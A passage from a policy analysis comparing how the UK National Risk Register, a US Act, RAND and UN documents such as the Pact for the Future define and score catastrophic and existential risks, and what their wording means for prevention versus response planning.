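The duty to write the annex was still in the US Code in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Enhanced catastrophic incident annex*, but that doesn't show that anyone had complied. The Act doesn't require the department to publish the annex, so one could exist without the public knowing. It is therefore unclear whether the department had written the annex or tested the strategy by October 2026.

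### The UK register

The UK government's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. Officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The register has no scenario for human extinction. Officials discount highly unlikely versions of an event before scoring it, so they would probably never score a plague that killed everyone.

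In the UK's National Risk Register, any event that kills more than 1,000 people in the UK gets the highest score for deaths, which officials label "catastrophic". The pandemic scenario in the 2023 edition involves up to 840,000 deaths but gets the same score for deaths as a disaster that kills 1,001.

The lowest of the five likelihood levels covers anything with less than a 0.2% chance of happening in the assessment period. That period is two years for attacks and five years for accidents and natural hazards. Ord's 3% chance of an existential pandemic in a century is equivalent to about 0.15% in five years, so it would fall into the lowest level. Compare it with an accident that has the same likelihood but kills 2,000 people:

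accident: 0.15% × 2,000 = 3 expected deaths

extinction: 0.15% × 69 million ≈ 100,000 expected deaths in the UK

The two would get the same scores for likelihood and deaths, although the second is about 35,000 times worse even if we count only British lives and give no weight to future generations.

The scale still makes sense for its main users, such as hospitals and fire services. They need to know which emergencies would overwhelm them, and 1,000 deaths in one event would overwhelm most of them. But ministers also use the assessment to decide what the country should prepare for, and they would learn more if the scale had additional levels at, say, 100,000 and 10 million deaths.

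A House of Lords committee concluded in its December 2021 report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, that the UK government was too secretive about risk and paid too little attention to unlikely but very severe events. The committee proposed a Government Chief Risk Officer and an Office for Preparedness and Resilience. Its recommendations concern extreme risks in general and don't distinguish extinction from disasters that leave survivors.

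For the 2023 register, officials extended the assessment period for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five, which can raise a risk's likelihood score. A natural disaster with a 5% chance per century has about a 0.10% chance of happening in two years, which is in the lowest likelihood level, and about a 0.26% chance in five years, which is in the next level up. Five years is still a short period for dangers that have never happened, and it is a sixth of the 30 years that the US Act requires. Officials also moved slow-moving or "chronic" risks, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, into a separate process.

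### The United Nations

The UN's disaster risk office has published papers that define the extreme categories of risk more precisely than most governments do. Willis and colleagues quote one that defines existential risk as leading to "either human extinction or the irreversible end of development". This is closer to Bostrom's definition than to the US Act's, because it includes a permanent collapse with survivors. Another paper uses the 10-million-death threshold for a global catastrophe.

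Willis and colleagues point out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million. Both exceed the definition's death threshold every year, but nobody lists them as global catastrophic risks, because the definition seems intended for sudden new events. Leaving them out is harmful if it affects what governments fund. Bostrom and Cirkovic themselves called it perverse for the study of possible catastrophes to draw attention away from actual ones.

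The UN's political documents are vaguer. In *Our Common Agenda*, his 2021 report on the organization's future, Secretary-General António Guterres called for an effort to define and identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks. He also proposed a special envoy for future generations and an emergency platform, a standing set of procedures for bringing governments, UN agencies and others together in a worldwide crisis.

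UN member states adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024. In its opening paragraphs, they warn of "rising catastrophic and existential risks" without defining either term. The practical commitment concerns "complex global shocks", events that severely disrupt a significant proportion of countries and people and affect several sectors at once. The Secretary-General had proposed much more, but governments only asked him to consider how the UN could respond better to these shocks within its existing authority.

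The definition of a complex global shock includes no minimum death toll and doesn't distinguish between a recession, a pandemic and the end of civilization. Governments also specified that an armed conflict isn't a complex global shock in itself, though its effects can contribute to one. A nuclear war would therefore count only because of the famine and economic collapse that followed.

A declaration attached to the Pact commits governments, though not legally, to protecting the interests of future generations, which it defines as all generations that "do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". The definition has no end date, so it includes people born a million years from now, but it assumes that they will exist. Someone who agrees with Narveson that we have no obligation to keep humanity going could sign the declaration without contradiction, because it concerns how to treat later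 generations and not whether there should be any. The declaration probably wasn't intended to take a position on that question.

| Framework | Is extinction named? | Highest level for deaths | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Act (2022) | Yes, as "existential risk" | No figure | 30 years |
| RAND assessment (2024) | Yes, as a separate outcome | Billions or more | Mainly the next decade |
| UK National Risk Register | No | More than 1,000 | Two or five years |
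| Pact for the Future (2024) | Only as undefined "existential risks" | No figure | Includes all future generations |

### What the wording changes

Planners who think mainly about casualties would probably favour stockpiles, warning systems and plans to keep the government running, while those who think mainly about extinction should pay more attention to prevention, especially of unprecedented dangers. Willis and colleagues list both kinds of measure for each hazard, which helps show what each group might overlook.

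| Hazard | Ways to prevent a catastrophe | Ways to respond and recover |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Safer systems; a pause in development | "Not applicable" |
| Nuclear war | Fewer weapons; less international tension | Stocks of food and medicine; continuity of government |
| Pandemic | Safer laboratories; less contact with animals that carry disease | Faster development of treatments; clearer public information |
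| Supervolcano | No credible option | Evacuation; replacement supplies |

They left the response to AI blank because nobody knows what an AI catastrophe would look like. A department working only on response would therefore have nothing to do about AI, and one working only on prevention would have nothing to do about supervolcanoes. The annex in the US Act is almost entirely about response because Congress required an assessment of existential risk but a strategy only for catastrophic incidents. This is the best documented effect of wording in any of these frameworks.

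The Act, however, requires US officials to list even very unlikely threats, including dangers that a British official can leave out as too improbable. Listing a danger doesn't guarantee funding, but nobody is likely to fund work on a danger that officials never considered.

The effect on spending is still conjecture. The Act's sections on assessment and planning don't allocate money to any hazard, and the Pact and the declaration don't create a budget for preventing extinction. The UK might plausibly spend more on preventing engineered pandemics if its scale had a level for tens of millions of deaths, but the government might instead assign the new level to its existing pandemic plans.

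The influence could also run the other way. FEMA already had relief plans, staff and exercises when Congress passed the Act, and Congress may have written the annex to fit what the agency could already do. A researcher could test this by finding a government that changed its scale and a similar one that didn't, then comparing how their spending on prevention and relief changed. The UK's change from two years to five could provide a small test, but COVID-19 altered so many budgets at about the same time that the effect of the new scale would be hard to isolate.
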